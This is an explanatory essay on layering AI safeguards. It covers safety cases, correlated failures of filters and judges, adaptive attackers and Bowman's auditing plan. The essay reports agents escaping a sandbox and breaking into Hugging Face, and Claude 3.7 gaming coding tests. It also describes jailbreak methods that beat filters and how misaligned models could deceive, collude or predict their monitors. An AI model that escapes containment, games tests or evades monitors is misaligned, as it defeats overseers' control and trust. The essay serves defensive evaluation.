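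Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, such as that people never succeed in under two weeks and that safeguards affect only how long an attempt takes. They hope to compensate by choosing pessimistic values. Even a rough version would be useful for comparing safeguards, because many of the uncertain numbers, such as the attempts per year, are the same with and without the safeguard and cancel out of the ratio. I would therefore trust the 85% in the example above more than the 0.02.

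### Safety cases

Clymer and colleagues build a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British defence standard. That paper distinguishes two kinds of safety case for AI. An inability case is an argument that the model isn't capable enough to do the harm, so safeguards hardly matter. A control case is an argument that the safeguards will prevent the harm even if the model is capable of it.

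A safety case covers all the safeguards together, so it doesn't measure what each one adds. But it breaks the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, which shows which claims would lose support if a safeguard failed. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the main claim depends on the testers being more skilled than the novices they stand in for. If that is false, every figure derived from the testers' work is too optimistic.

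On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed extending the practice from release to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and reward, and it can do damage if it has tools and finds a way onto the internet. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before.

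Under OpenAI's proposed training guidelines, several senior managers would review each case and any of them could veto the run, IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alarm in time. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

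By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was judging at each stage whether its combined protections were sufficient, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A company can make that judgement without removing individual safeguards to test what each one adds, and it can be right about the total while spending money on layers that add nothing. The managers who hold the vetoes may also have a conflict of interest, because they work for the company that wants the model.

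OpenAI has since suggested that all developers should have to show adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

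### Asking experts

Where nobody has run a test, researchers sometimes ask experts which measures work. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, including biological weapons and disruption of critical services. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed for incident reporting, 62% to 87% for independent audits before release, and 51% to 84% for filters on inputs and outputs.

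These percentages show how many experts think a measure helps, not how much harm it prevents. A measure that 90% of experts believe helps a little would rank above one that 50% believe helps enormously. The survey also asked respondents to assume that the law would require the measures, companies would carry them out well and competent regulators would oversee them. The results therefore leave out problems with implementation, which may be where Ontario's surgical checklists failed. Only 7.9% of the respondents, about six people, worked in industry, where they might have seen the measures in use.

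Uuk and colleagues also had each expert choose a preferred combination of up to ten measures, which comes closer to showing what each measure adds to the others. An even better survey would ask experts how likely a specific harm is with a given set of safeguards, and then with one more. The answers would still be guesses, though researchers could later check some of them, as NHTSA checked car safety features against crash data. For now, surveys are most useful for deciding what to test first.

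### The missing crash test

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky gives four reasons why good test results may mean much less for AI than for cars. A car maker can crash a test car and learn roughly what would happen on the road. Faults that the crash test misses will probably show up at low speed in an empty car park, and the worst outcome is usually a few accidents and a recall.

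Karnofsky gives four reasons why it is hard to test whether an AI system is safe. The first is that a system that behaves well in tests may only have become better at hiding its bad behaviour, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong hid his doping for years. The second is that a system may behave well while people can shut it down and change once they can't. Karnofsky compares this to King Lear, who judged his daughters' love while he still had a kingdom to give away. Nobody can safely test for this by giving an AI system a real chance to seize power. The third is that the systems of the time were too weak to show the behaviour that worried him, so studying them was like testing human medicines on mice. The fourth is that systems far more capable than people might defeat every method that worked on weaker ones.

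Karnofsky concedes that testers can check for toxic language fairly easily, and he expected the problem with mice to be temporary. That problem has eased. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, so researchers now have a real example of such behaviour.

A developer can test safeguards without knowing the model's goals, just as engineers can test a crash barrier without knowing why a driver would leave the road. Testers can tell a model to escape from its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs, and see whether the sandbox holds. OpenAI does this continuously, with teams of its strongest models trying to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from.

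Developers can also test a safeguard by replaying real incidents. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI ran its expanded monitoring system on the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is a comparison with and without the safeguard, but it covers only one case, and OpenAI had expanded the system after learning about that case. The recorded agents also couldn't react to being monitored.

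A separate incident in September is better evidence in one respect, because it was new. A model in training got onto the internet through a configuration error, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alarm three minutes later.

The reply works well for accidents and most misuse. Clymer and colleagues, for example, argue that helping a novice attacker would be unlikely to serve a misaligned model's aims, so the model would have little reason to behave differently in their tests. When the danger comes from a misaligned model itself, the reply depends on the model really trying to escape when testers tell it to. If it holds back, the sandbox looks stronger than it is, and more trials won't correct the error.

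## Whether safeguards fail on the same cases

Two safeguards are much better than one only if they usually miss different cases. Long before AI models had filters, some software engineers proposed N-version programming to make critical software more reliable. Separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and acts on the majority's answer. The method assumes that programmers who work separately will make mistakes that show up on different inputs.

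### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working separately from the same specification, 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs.

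Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on only about 700 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 126 times. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed.

A second version was still well worth having. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that two versions picked at random both failed on about 13 inputs in a million, over 50 times less often than a single version failed. But the multiplication rule predicts a joint failure on only about one input in three million, so joint failures were roughly 36 times more common than predicted.

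*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the mistakes behind the joint failures. Some students had made the same mistake. Others had made logically unrelated mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. Different code by different authors was therefore not enough to make the failures independent. The experiment covered only one small problem and used student programmers, so the factor of 36 may not apply elsewhere.

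### How difficulty alone makes failures coincide

Duplicate machine parts tend to wear out at different times, so spares work well. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991) warns that this reasoning may not hold for software, where the faults are in the design. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that some inputs are harder than others, which is enough to make separately written programs fail on the same ones.

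Suppose half of all dangerous cases are easy, and any safeguard misses 1% of them. The other half are hard, and any safeguard misses 19% of them. Each safeguard then misses 10% of cases overall. If two safeguards fail independently within each group, they both miss 0.01% of the easy cases and 3.61% of the hard ones. Together they miss 1.81% of all cases, more than the 1% you get by multiplying their overall miss rates. The rate is higher because 95% of the cases the first safeguard misses are hard, and the second is more likely to miss those too.

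In general, let θ be the chance that a safeguard misses a particular case. Then

share missed by both = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between cases, and here it is 0.81%. It can't be negative, so in this model safeguards never do better together than the multiplication rule predicts. The rule is off by a larger factor as layers are added. Three such safeguards would miss 0.34% of cases rather than the predicted 0.1%, and ten would miss about 300 times as many as predicted.

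Ten layers would miss only about three cases in 100 million. Unlike the beta-factor model, Eckhardt and Lee's model has no fixed lower limit on the miss rate unless some cases defeat every safeguard.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs that teams deliberately write by different methods. Cases that are hard for method A may be easy for method B, and the formula becomes

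share missed by both = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if the same cases are hard for both methods, and negative if the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other. Suppose A misses 1% of the first half of the cases and 19% of the second, while B misses 19% of the first and 1% of the second. Each misses 10% overall, but together they miss 0.19%, about a fifth of the 1% that the multiplication rule gives. Data filtering and circuit breaking come close to this, since each blocks a route that the other leaves open. Using different safeguards helps only if different cases are hard for each, which may not be true of two similar filters from different companies.

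### Seven safeguards around one model

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured how much the failures of AI safeguards overlap. It tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open language model with weak safety training, using 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The main attack was a program that surrounds a request with sentences from a fixed pool, keeps the prompts that work best and recombines them over 30 rounds. The program ran three times against each safeguard separately, with information about which one it was attacking.

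They tried a second attack, in which another language model rewrites the request after seeing the reply. This attack had about a thirtieth as many tries as the first, which probably explains why most of its success rates are lower.

| Safeguard | Success of recombining attack | Success of rewriting attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
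| Filter for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe on an early layer of the model | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Majority vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model, a separate classifier | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Only the guard model did much to stop the first attack. It flagged the framing sentences as an attempt to break the rules, but it missed many of the requests that the second attack had reworded to look innocent. A developer who had tried only the first attack would have kept the guard model and dropped the instruction, even though the instruction worked best against the second.

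Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three kinds of failure that people often confuse. Two safeguards may be weak on the same harmful request, so that an attacker can beat each one with a different prompt. They may fail on exactly the same prompt, which is what matters when both check one message. Or an attacker may beat the whole stack at once. Measuring one of these doesn't replace measuring another. For example, an attacker might have one prompt that beats a filter and another that beats a guard model, both asking for the same recipe, but no prompt that beats both.

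### What the correlations mean

To measure overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed used the correlation φ, which is 0 if two safeguards' failures are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases. If the safeguards fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two safeguards that each miss 10% of cases, a φ of 0.5 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 5.5%. In the example with easy and hard cases, φ is only 0.09, yet the joint miss rate is almost double what the multiplication rule gives.

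Across the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, φ for weakness on the same requests ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These values don't show that the safeguards share blind spots, because two safeguards that did nothing would have produced a φ of about 0.6. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack repeatedly on the model with no safeguards and compared those runs with one another, which gave an average φ of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.03, well within the scatter of the measurements.

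Difficulty accounts for most of the correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated its share in two ways. First they measured how often the attack got each request past the unprotected model, and used this to adjust for difficulty. The average φ of the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. They then fitted a model in which the chance of a successful attack depends only on the safeguard and the request:

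log-odds of success = weakness of the safeguard + ease of the request

In the fitted model, as in Eckhardt and Lee's, the safeguards fail independently on requests of equal difficulty. The model predicted a φ of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value. The rest could come from shared weaknesses, the benchmark, or grading errors.

Strong safeguards are hard to study this way. The guard model let so little through in the first attack that its φ with the others was close to zero, which is almost no evidence about whether it tends to fail on the same cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed had the same problem with Llama-2, a more carefully trained model against which the attack succeeded only about 15% of the time. Repeated attacks on the unprotected Llama-2 gave φ values from 0.17 to 0.50, too wide a range to use as a baseline for any pair. Adjusting for difficulty removed only 34% of the correlation for Llama-2.

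### The same prompt and the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. The filter for improbable text and the early probe had a φ of 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so the user always received the unprotected model's answer. Two other safeguards blocked 37 prompts between them. These safeguards did almost nothing, but without the unprotected model as a control, a reader would conclude from the correlations that they share a weakness.

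A high block rate can mislead too. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but barely changed how many attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

The attack succeeded 2% of the time against all seven safeguards together and 3% of the time against the guard model alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Without the guard model, the other six together let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs, and none did better than the stronger safeguard in it did alone.

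They compared these results with an estimate that a developer could make without attacking the stack, which is the share of requests that got past every safeguard in separate tests. This estimate made the stack look safer than it was. It was 47% for the six safeguards, ten percentage points below the measured success rate, and it was seven to nine points too low for the pairs. They attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but chance variation between attack runs could explain much of it. Two attack runs on the unprotected model each succeed 74% of the time, and with a φ of 0.62 they both succeed on only about 67% of requests, a gap of seven points even though there are no safeguards to interact.

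The evidence that the safeguards interact is much stronger for false alarms. Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change how the model answers, and together they made it refuse requests that it would have answered with only one of them in place. On a second set of harmless requests, the stack refused 398 out of 400. Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model would raise the refusal rate on the first set from 26% to 83%, with no measurable gain in safety against this attack.

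Both models were small and several years old, every attack was a single message, and another language model graded the answers. The conclusion about the pairs did not change when Alotaibi and Ahmed replaced disputed grades with a person's. Newer safeguards on larger models could behave differently.

### Fixed rules and language-model judges

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied five safeguards meant to stop AI agents from doing damage, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. Each safeguard reads an action the agent proposes and decides whether to let it run. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that match dangerous patterns in the text. The other four were language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

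Yang tested all five safeguards on the same 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block. The table shows how many of the 560 got through.

| Safeguards | Dangerous actions missed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 59 | |
| Haiku | 59 | |
| Rules | 75 | |
| Opus and Haiku | 29 | 6 |
| Opus and rules | 7 | 8 |

Someone who already runs Opus would gain much more from adding the rules than from adding Haiku, even though the rules alone miss more actions than Haiku alone. Of the 59 actions that Opus misses, the rules catch 52 and Haiku catches 30.

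Yang converts joint miss rates into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", which is how many independent safeguards would give the same result:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

The score is ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g), where g is the geometric mean of the safeguards' separate miss rates. Two safeguards score 2 if they fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases. If their miss rates differ, the lowest possible score is somewhat above 1. Opus and Haiku each miss 10.5% and jointly miss 5.2%, so they score ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. Opus and the rules score about 2.1.

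The safeguards could also send an action to a person for review, which doesn't stop the action if no person is available. GPT-5.5 asked for review 47 times, so its miss rate is 1.4% if review counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. Yang reports both versions, and the choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. When review counts as a miss, pairs of judges score 1.22 to 1.44, and pairs of a judge with the rules score 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges together score 1.65, less than two independent safeguards would.

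Using a second judge from another company helped little. Yang tested a DeepSeek judge on two of the three collections of actions. Its pairings with the other judges scored 1.26 to 1.34, about the same as a pair of Anthropic judges.

### Counting what each addition catches

Yang also counted how many dangerous actions each addition caught that the existing stack had missed. With review counted as a miss, the three Anthropic judges together missed 32 of the 560. GPT-5.5 caught 13 of these, and the rules caught 28. Yang repeated the test with every other set of three judges. The rules caught 17 to 22 of the actions each set missed, while the remaining judge caught at most six.

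A safeguard's accuracy alone did not predict how many of the judges' misses it would catch. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule system's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the extra rules caught nothing that any set of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions when used alone, yet it caught two or three that each set of judges had missed.

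These results do not prove that rules and judges fail independently. Yang set limits for independence before computing the test statistics, and the results did not meet them. One measure was the odds ratio, which compares a judge's odds of missing an action that the rules missed with its odds of missing one that they caught. A ratio of 1 means the misses are unrelated. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data are consistent with any ratio from 0.31 to 10, because the two jointly missed only two actions.

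The rules also had an advantage because Yang developed them, and two of the three collections of actions had helped to shape them. On the third, which covers cloud services and similar systems, the rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions. There they beat a second judge in only one of 12 comparisons when review counted as a miss, and in none when it counted as a catch. Yang also tested the rules on 558 dangerous commands from another research team, and they missed 431. The overlap between their failures and the judges' was about halfway between what independent failures would produce and complete overlap.

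Difficulty again explains part of the overlap between judges, but Yang's estimates of its share range from 32% to 62%, depending on which other safeguards are used to measure difficulty. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the safeguards, but an attacker who knew the rules could write a command that matches none of them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair of safeguards with distinctive shared weaknesses, while Yang found that judges overlap far more with each other than with rules. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted a failure only when Vicuna gave a harmful answer, so Vicuna's weaknesses affected every result. Yang counted only the safeguards' decisions. Together, the studies suggest that adding a different kind of safeguard can help a great deal, provided it catches some attacks designed to evade it.

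### Choosing one more layer

A buyer can decide with less testing than either study needed. They can start by collecting the dangerous cases that get past the current safeguards and running each candidate on only those cases. In Yang's data, this would have meant running GPT-5.5 and the rules on just 32 actions. The rules caught 17 that GPT-5.5 missed, and GPT-5.5 caught two that the rules missed, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

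The test cases should come from more than one kind of attack, because the guard model looked excellent against one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacks and ordinary against the other. Each case should also be an attack that works when the candidate safeguard is off. Otherwise the buyer may pay for a probe like the one that blocked 514 prompts to little effect.

The final check is to attack the complete stack and run ordinary harmless requests through it, since seven safeguards together refused requests that none refused alone. If the new layer passes, the buyer still has to repeat the comparison whenever anything changes. In Yang's study, an older version of Opus answered 50 of the 112 batches sent to the newest one, and usually only the log recorded which model had replied. A company could therefore measure how well its safeguards work together and then unknowingly run a different combination.

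### Seven alignment techniques

Alotaibi and Ahmed and Yang could count failures. No such counts exist for techniques meant to keep very capable AI systems from pursuing unintended aims, so Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, used judgement to assess which of seven conditions might make each of seven techniques fail.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies train models today. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model does much of the rating, following written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that it will learn what the supervisor meant without copying the supervisor's errors.

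The other four are more varied. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering, which includes circuit breaking, finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and changes them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, trains a better system on the combined result, and repeats the process.

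Dung and Mai's seven conditions are:

- *Safety tax*: developers can't or won't accept the technique's total cost, including lost performance.
- *Capability*: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- *Deception*: models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims.
- *Collusion*: AI systems cooperate to defeat the checks they are supposed to provide on one another.
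- *Emergent misalignment*: narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in general.
- *Evaluation*: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- *Generalisation*: a model behaves well in training but carries the wrong lesson into new situations.

In their table, "yes" means that the condition could make the technique fail.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
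|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

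RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are all cheap to adopt, and they share five of the seven failure conditions. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation match on all seven. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the training process that all three build on. Each starts with a model that has already learned most of its abilities, then corrects its behaviour using feedback that someone must be able to give accurately. A developer who used all three would still have little protection if, for example, the model had learned to deceive before the feedback began.

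Representation engineering is an exception to the pattern of cheap techniques failing together. Dung and Mai describe it as inexpensive, and only two conditions in the table could defeat it. They recommend research on combining it with debate. According to the table, the two share only one weakness, bad generalisation, though it is unclear whether debate would be affordable or work in practice. Cheap techniques may therefore fail together less because they are cheap than because so many of them build on the same training process.

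### How far a table of judgements can go

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and expect new evidence to change it. The table's entries are the judgements of two researchers, and some conflict with their explanations in the text. In the table, for instance, deception and collusion would not defeat iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai write that the systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. They also count extreme capability as a danger for Scientist AI, though they mark it as unclear in the table.

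A "yes" also means only that the chance of failure is more than negligible. If deception made one technique fail 2% of the time and another 80%, both would get a "yes" in the table. Counting shared entries therefore doesn't give a correlation usable in a formula. The conditions also aren't equally likely, and Dung and Mai don't estimate their probabilities.

The choice of rows also matters, because Dung and Mai leave out monitoring, limits on what an AI system can do, and other measures that might help after training has failed. Easy additions, such as inoculation prompting against emergent misalignment, could also change some entries. The table is most useful for choosing which combinations to test.

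### The same hard cases

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had made a broader version of this argument, objecting that the methods in Cleo Nardo's plan would mostly fail on the same hard cases. He cited a list of dangers by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, who argues that training a system towards a goal does not reliably make it adopt that goal. If so, a second method that relies on training would fail along with the first.

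In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, Wentworth argues that θ is close to 1 for the cases that matter most. If so, adding more methods would reduce ordinary failures but have almost no effect on catastrophic ones. The overall failure rate could fall a great deal and give developers false confidence. The last column of Dung and Mai's table gives his argument some support, since six of the seven techniques depend on training to generalise in the right way.

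One of Nardo's defenders answered that a well-built combination should keep the safety guarantees of all its parts, so if it fails, no single method would have succeeded either. This argument, like Nardo's own case for installing everything, depends on the parts not interfering. Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack shows that safeguards can interfere. Dung and Mai also point out that debate and iterated amplification teach abilities and good behaviour together, while most current methods add good behaviour afterwards.

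Wentworth's objection is weaker against measures that only contain a system, which Nardo's defenders thought were best suited to layering. A sandbox doesn't depend on whether training generalised well, so it need not fail for the same reason as safeguards that do. But a system capable enough to escape a sandbox may also get past a monitor, so the two could still fail together.

Neither side has measured how many dangerous cases every method misses. In Yang's test, only two of 560 dangerous actions were missed by both the rules and all four judges. But people wrote those actions to test safeguards, so the result is little evidence of how safeguards would perform against a misaligned model that is trying to avoid being caught.

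### When companies share a contractor

Safeguards at different companies can also fail from a common cause. Meta and Google both had breaches connected with AI testing in 2026, both involving the same contractor, Irregular, which tests the security of AI models. Because they shared a contractor, the two companies were less independent than they looked, even though they had separate staff, models and security teams. This does not prove that the same mistake caused both breaches.

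Companies have good reasons to share a contractor, because few firms have the skills to test advanced models, and one that works for several companies can apply what it learns from one to the others. But a mistake in the contractor's standard setup can also spread to every client. Adding safeguards inside one client may not help if those safeguards all depend on that setup.

Companies can look for shared causes of failure without running any attacks. For each safeguard, they can list the underlying model, the training data, the cloud service, the contractor and the people who can switch it off. Anything listed for several safeguards is a possible common cause of failure. Companies can then disable it in a controlled test and see how many of the safeguards still work.

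## Attackers and models that adapt to the safeguards

Most of the miss rates above come from fixed sets of cases. Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, and nobody rewrote Yang's proposed actions to get past the safeguards. An adaptive attacker studies the safeguards and changes the attack in response, so these rates may be a poor guide to how often the safeguards would miss such attacks. A misaligned model may also adapt its actions to the safeguards, and it has some advantages that an outsider lacks.

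### Why choosing the cases matters

A miss rate is an average over the kinds of case in a test. If kind i makes up a share qᵢ of the test, and the safeguard misses a share θᵢ of that kind, then

measured miss rate = q₁θ₁ + q₂θ₂ + … + qₖθₖ

An attacker who knows which kind of attack the safeguard misses most often will use only that kind, so the miss rate that matters is the largest θ.

Suppose a company tests its safeguards on harmful requests, of which 95% are plain, 4% are reworded, and 1% are spread over several conversations. It already runs filter A and can add only one more safeguard. Filter B is much like A, while monitor C checks each account's whole history. The table shows how much each would miss, assuming that the safeguards fail independently within each kind of request.

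| Safeguards | Plain | Reworded | Spread out | Whole test | Attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 90% | 2.25% | 90% |
| B | 2% | 10% | 90% | 3.2% | 90% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 10% | 59.5% | 60% |
| A and B | 0.02% | 1% | 81% | 0.87% | 81% |
| A and C | 0.6% | 6% | 9% | 0.90% | 9% |

An attacker who spreads requests out will get past A and B 81% of the time, but past A and C only 9% of the time. The two pairs still look equally good on the whole test, and C alone looks almost worthless, because only one test case in a hundred is an attack of this kind. Running more tests with the same mix wouldn't change that, so the company needs a separate miss rate for each kind of attack. Google DeepMind's probe, for example, did far worse on disguised attacks than its overall error suggested.

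Choosing which kind of request to send doesn't always help the attacker. If two safeguards are each strong where the other is weak, as in the example based on Littlewood and Miller's model, together they may miss the same small share of every kind, so no kind works better than another. To do better, the attacker has to invent a kind of request that the test didn't include, and no average over the test can show how well that would work.

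How quickly an attacker finds a weakness depends on what they learn from each failed attempt. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 100 tries. Safeguards are like the clicking lock if an attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt and then work on that layer alone. The effort of beating each layer then adds up, whereas the multiplication rule assumes that the odds of getting past each layer multiply. A developer can make it harder to attack layers separately by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request, and by closing accounts that keep probing.

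FAR.AI, a research organisation, found in 2025 that layered filters that stopped every conventional attack could still often fail against an attack designed to defeat the layers.

### Weak layers against a strong opponent

In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, Oscar Delaney (posting as OscarD, 2025) argues that an intelligent opponent can probe every layer and aim at the weakest point of each, so a sufficiently capable one may get through any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. Chris Leong, replying to him, compared weak layers to a line of six children in front of a tank. Delaney's example is government hackers who can use software flaws that nobody else knows about. He thinks no amount of consumer-grade firewalls, antivirus software and access controls would keep them out, and that one highly secure layer would be better.

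The multiplication rule assumes that each layer has an independent chance of stopping the attack. In Delaney's account, each layer has a strength, and the attacker passes every layer whose strength is below their skill. Five layers of strength 3 would then stop the same attackers as one layer of strength 3, while a single layer of strength 7 would stop many more.

Whether real layers behave like this depends on what each additional one costs the attacker. If F is the cost of acquiring the skill and c is the cost of using it on one layer, then

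cost of beating n layers = F + n × c

Suppose the skill takes 1,000 hours to acquire. If each layer then takes two hours to beat, beating one layer takes 1,002 hours in total and beating ten takes 1,020, so the nine extra layers make almost no difference. If each layer takes 200 hours, one layer takes 1,200 hours in total and ten take 3,000, and many attackers would find 3,000 hours too much. Delaney's argument holds only if c, the time needed to beat each layer, is small, as it would be if a single flaw opened every layer.

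The best reply is in Delaney's own list of reasons for layering. A layer that is unlikely to stop an attack may still delay it, alert the defenders and use up the attacker's resources, as a border outpost does against an invading army. He accepts that layers that have only a small chance of stopping an attack, or that make one only modestly harder, could be very useful for AI if their failures were less correlated.

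Alerts are probably the most valuable of these benefits, but they depend on somebody having time to respond. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, the alarm came early enough that a person on duty would have had far more time than they needed to shut the agents down. If the harm is complete as soon as a model gives someone a dangerous answer, an alarm a minute later can only help investigators. A skilled attacker may also avoid setting off the alarm.

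Another commenter, zeshen, objected to the choice between many weak layers and one strong one. Zeshen wrote that in safety engineering, the Swiss cheese model is a reminder to add a second barrier because even an excellent one is not 100% effective, and that it doesn't excuse making either barrier weak. Delaney answered that defenders with limited resources still have to choose.

I think Delaney is right about the opponents he has in mind, governments and superhuman AI systems, but most people who misuse a chatbot are neither. The novices Clymer and colleagues imagine may give up after a few weeks, so even a layer that only wastes their time can stop some of them. A developer should therefore decide which opponents a stack of safeguards is for before counting its layers.

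### How a misaligned model differs from an outside attacker

An outsider can usually try again after a failure, perhaps from a new account. A misaligned model takes a bigger risk, because developers who catch it once may retrain it or switch it off. This gives defenders an advantage they don't have against jailbreakers, if they notice the failed attempt and act on it.

But a misaligned model also has advantages. Its training data may include descriptions of the safeguards, or it may have helped write their code. If its monitor is a copy of the same model, it may be able to predict the monitor's behavior well. And developers keep changing the model in response to test results, which can train it to pass the tests without making it better aligned.

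Samuel Bowman, an alignment researcher, built a plan around repeated testing in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Bowman doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed. He proposes instead to catch and correct the attempts that fail:

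1. Developers take a model that has finished its general training and fine-tune it to be helpful, honest and harmless, using methods that already exist.
2. At several points along the way, they audit it with many methods in parallel. Some examine the model's internal activity, and others test its behaviour in situations where it isn't playing the usual assistant.
3. If a check gives a warning, they look for the cause. They might read training logs, search the training data, or run the same test on saved earlier versions to see when the problem began.
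4. They rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change whatever seems to have caused the problem, and train again.
5. They repeat this until the warnings stop. If training keeps failing in the same way, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment looks intractable.
6. They release the model gradually, inside and outside the company, and keep monitoring it. A serious warning sends them back to step 3.

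Anthropic followed part of this process with Claude 3.7. Evaluations of partly trained versions showed the model cheating on coding tasks by passing the tests without properly doing the work. Changes to training reduced the problem, but Bowman says the released model still took similar shortcuts and could be frustrating to use. The example is therefore better evidence that developers can find faults early than that they can remove them.

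Bowman's plan depends on his hypothesis that the warnings will probably stop after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model that reaches this point is very likely to be aligned. He isn't certain of either part.

### Why Bowman expects about six checks to be enough

Bowman thinks none of the checks is reliable enough to use alone, but about half a dozen, each built to a high standard, should detect any potentially catastrophic misalignment in "early AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He uses this term for models that are roughly as capable as human experts in at least some important fields.

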